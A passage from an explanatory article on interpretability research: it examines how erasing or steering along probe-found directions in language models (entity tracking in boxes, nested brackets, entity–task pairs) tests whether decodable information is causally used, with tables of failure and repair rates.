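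Erasing the signal at "jar" was enough to bring the jar back into the model's answer, which would not happen if the model had a second, independent route to the correct answer. It might still have a second route that depends on the first, because the box number comes later and can draw on the vector at "jar". Erasing the early signal might then weaken both routes. Tang and colleagues could check this by running their box-number probe after erasing the signal at "jar".

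The model's next-word scores also suggest that removal is mostly global. Adding a sentence that removes an object lowered that object's rank among the possible next words, even when the query was about a different box. The effect was larger when the boxes matched, so the model probably has some box-specific mechanism too, but Tang and colleagues think it is too weak to override the global one. They don't know how the signal gets from the object's name to the end of the query. To test whether the model sends the object's list position, they copied the whole REMOVE sentence's activations between texts, but the answer changed as predicted in only about 15 per cent of cases.

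### Three failures that the signal predicts

In the ordinary Boxes texts, no object appears twice in the same world, so they can't show whether a signal means "removed" or "removed from this box". Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of text, 300 of each, in which the two meanings lead to different answers. Each text below is a shortened version of their example.

| Kind of text | Example | Question | The model should include |
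|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | the hat |
| Same name in two boxes | A pill is in Box 0, and a jar and a pill are in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | the pill |
| Object put back | The peach is in Box 1. Remove the peach. Put the peach in Box 0. | What is in Box 0? | the peach |

The next table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the "removed" signal at the object's name fixed the error. The repair rates cover only the texts where the error occurred and use the best single layer.

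| Kind of text | 13B fails | 70B fails | 13B repaired | 70B repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same name in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The texts with two pills are the cleanest test because removing one pill clearly leaves the other, yet CodeLlama-13B left the remaining pill out of its answer more than half the time. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that never held it is more ambiguous, since a reader might reasonably assume that the writer named the wrong box and that the hat is gone.

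Some failures may not be due to the signal, because CodeLlama-13B often leaves objects out of its answers anyway. The repairs help to separate these failures from the ones the signal causes. Erasing the signal restored the object in 55 per cent (0.84 × 0.66) of all the wrong-box texts, 41 per cent of the texts with two pills, and 15 per cent of the texts where someone put the object back.

The low repair rate for objects that someone put back makes sense, because the model also has to work out which instruction came last, and erasing one signal doesn't help with that. The 50 per cent repair rate for the 70B model means little because it is based on only about three failures (1 per cent of 300 texts).

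That 1 per cent is a problem for the simplest version of the explanation. If Llama-3.1-70B dropped every object with a "removed" signal, it should fail when someone puts the peach back. Perhaps it gives more weight to the last instruction that names an object. That instruction is the PUT for the peach, which gives the right answer, and the REMOVE for the hat and the pill, which gives the wrong one. This would fit the model's pattern of failures, but the model fails on too few of the hat and pill texts to be following such a rule all the time.

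### When erasing a signal changes nothing

A failed erasure, like the one at the box number, doesn't prove that the model ignores the signal. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied this problem in small two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets. In a sequence such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket.

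Sharma and colleagues' probe could read the depth of nesting, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. Erasing the depth direction did not affect accuracy in the harder versions of the task. But when they blocked attention from each closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when they blocked a random link. The transformers seemed to answer by looking up the right bracket, much as CodeLlama-13B looks up an object's name, without needing the depth.

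Attention compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions found by probing from the queries and keys, and the attention weight on the matching bracket, normally close to 1, fell by 0.78 to 0.89. So, contrary to what the earlier erasure suggested, the model does use these directions to find the bracket. That erasure may have come too late to matter, since the probes read the output of the last layer, after attention had already located the bracket. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite this study and *When and How Long?* (2026), a paper on temporal reasoning by Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, for the point that decodability alone doesn't establish use.

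An erasure can also fail because the probe found a poor direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) erased directions linked to models changing their answers. Erasing a direction with a probe score of 0.63 or 0.71 had no effect on behavior, even though the 0.63 score was statistically significant. Erasing one that scored 0.78 reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models aren't enough to set a threshold, but they do show that a better-than-chance probe score isn't enough to choose a direction to erase.

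If an erasure changes the answer, the cause may be damage to something else. In the PUT texts, erasing the signal at the new object's name often made CodeLlama-13B get the original objects wrong too. In about 80 per cent of these errors, it named an object next to the right one in the text. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a similar problem with medical questions. Erasing a direction linked to errors lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which the paper attributes to overlap between that direction and the ones the model needs for the task.

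Erasing random directions is therefore an important comparison. When Sharma and colleagues erased eight directions aligned with their probe for the distance between brackets, accuracy fell by 1.5 points, whereas erasing eight random directions lowered it by 49 points on average. In such a small network, a large drop after an erasure would mean very little without this comparison. Tang and colleagues guard against general damage by checking that the other objects stay in the answer, but also erasing random directions would be a useful addition.

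Even a direction that passes these checks may mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) erased a probe direction and changed a model's behavior on 18 per cent of statements. To find out which parts of the direction mattered, the paper used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of separate features. Erasing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed behavior on 7 per cent of statements. Erasing 16 features chosen for both alignment with the probe and influence on the output changed behavior on 12 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for random features.

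### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

A probe can sometimes read the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) measured how often this happens in 16 models. Each text paired eight entities with tasks, followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction and then a question about one entity. Choosing at random among the eight pairs would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, which is the present-set baseline.

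On the texts that a model got wrong, the probe's median accuracy was 29 per cent, ranging from 8 per cent for Pythia-410M to 65 per cent for OPT-1.3B. Two models made too few errors to include. To check that the probes read more than mentions, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list of pairs the same and asked about each entity in turn. The probe's answer followed the entity in the question, beating the 12.5 per cent baseline by 37 percentage points on average.

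If a probe finds the right box but the model names the wrong one, that does not prove the model had the answer and lost it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample, adapted here to boxes. Suppose the apple is equally likely to be in Box 0 or Box 1, and the model's final vector records which. The model computes one score for each box from this vector and answers with the higher-scoring box.

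| Apple's location | Score for Box 0 | Score for Box 1 | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 0 | 0 | −2 | Box 0 | Box 0 |
| Box 1 | 0 | −1 | Box 0 | Box 1 |

The model always answers Box 0, so it is wrong whenever the apple is in Box 1. A probe on the final vector gives the correct box in all of these cases. But the scores contain the same information, since the score for Box 1 is −1 exactly when the apple is there. The model keeps the location but gives Box 1 too low a score in every text.

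In general, if Z is the right answer, R the final vector and S the set of scores, the information lost between the vector and the scores is

I(Z; R | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R)

where the two terms on the right are the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the scores or the vector. In the example, both are zero. Comparing a probe with the model's answer doesn't measure this difference, because the answer shows only which score was highest. The fair comparison is between a decoder trained on the vector and a decoder trained on the scores.

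Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison for Pythia-1.4B early in its training and at the end. They trained and tested the decoders on different wordings and scored them by log loss, which penalizes a decoder for giving the right answer a low probability.

| | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the model got wrong | 232 | 193 |
| Vector decoder's accuracy | 4.7% | 14.0% |
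| Score decoder's accuracy | 2.6% | 18.1% |
| Vector decoder's advantage in log loss | −1.81 | −0.01 |
| 95 per cent interval | −2.05 to −1.56 | −0.18 to 0.16 |

At the end of training, neither decoder had a detectable advantage. This doesn't support the idea that the model loses the answer at the last step, but it is only weak evidence against that idea. Neither decoder did much better than the present-set baseline, which was about 17 per cent because each text contained six tasks. In other tests on the same fully trained model, a probe on a selected layer gave the right answer for 225 of the model's 272 errors. The decoder comparison didn't reproduce the success it was meant to explain, perhaps because it used only the final vector, new wordings and 20 training examples for each possible answer.

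Some of the model's errors were near misses. The right task's score ranked second in 5 per cent of the early errors and 22 per cent of the late ones.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

Researchers can also add information to the activations instead of erasing it. In *Legible Failures*, if the probe and the model disagreed about the answer, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the model's vector away from its own answer and towards the probe's:

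h′ = h + ½‖h‖u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector, and u is the unit vector pointing from the average vector for the model's answer to the average vector for the probe's answer. The method doesn't use the correct answer, and it makes no change when the probe and the model agree.

These texts had six pairs, so the baseline was again 17 per cent. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 28. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

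| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired, probe's answer | Errors repaired, random direction | Errors repaired, right answer | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32 | 75 | 67 | 8 | 94 | 93 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49 | 76 | 63 | 3 | 96 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36 | 47 | 29 | 6 | 54 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25 | 29 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89 | 90 | 52 | 18 | 100 | 94 |

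Random pushes of the same size repaired far fewer errors, so the repairs depended on the direction of the push, not just on the disturbance it caused. Pushing towards the right answer shows how much the chosen layer and token can affect the output. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even this repaired only 18 per cent of errors, so a better probe wouldn't have helped much. As the last column shows, steering could also replace a correct answer with an incorrect one when the probe was wrong and the model was right.

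Steering tests need a check that the method can work. For this check, Ravulapalli and colleagues added the output direction for the right answer at the last layer, which repaired at least 99 per cent of errors in every model. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a steering experiment that failed its check, and rightly draws no conclusion from it. That failure differs from the null results in *Lagged Coupling* (2026), where stronger pushes along the probe's direction still had no more effect than random pushes of the same size.

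Successful steering shows that the direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses it. Pushing towards the right answer works even if the model never encoded that answer, because the researcher supplies it. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests after 8,000 steps of training, pushing Pythia-1.4B towards the right answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, while pushing it towards the probe's answer repaired only 56. By the end of training, the two methods repaired 241 and 174 of 271 errors. The layer could therefore already control the output at step 8,000, before steering towards the probe's answer worked well.

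Counting only the errors that steering repairs would also hide the ones it introduces. At step 8,000, steering towards the probe's answer slightly lowered accuracy over all the texts, from 25.5 to 23.8 per cent. At the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3 to 75.3 per cent. The probe may have improved, or the model may have become more sensitive to steering. Ravulapalli and Chadha can't tell which, because their saved results don't include whether the probe was right about each repaired error.

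A researcher could test whether the model normally uses these directions by erasing them on texts that the model answers correctly. If the model relies on them, it should then get more of these texts wrong than when the researcher erases random directions.

The steering results also concern only pairs that never change. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested changed pairs by adding an instruction that overwrote a pair, which is the closest match in their study to someone moving an apple. The probe then gave the right answer for only 31 per cent of the cases Pythia-1.4B got wrong, which they describe as close to the present-set baseline. In most of those cases, the probe therefore gave no correct answer to steer towards. Stating the overwriting rule in the text didn't help the model. Its accuracy was 22 per cent with the rule and 25 per cent without it.
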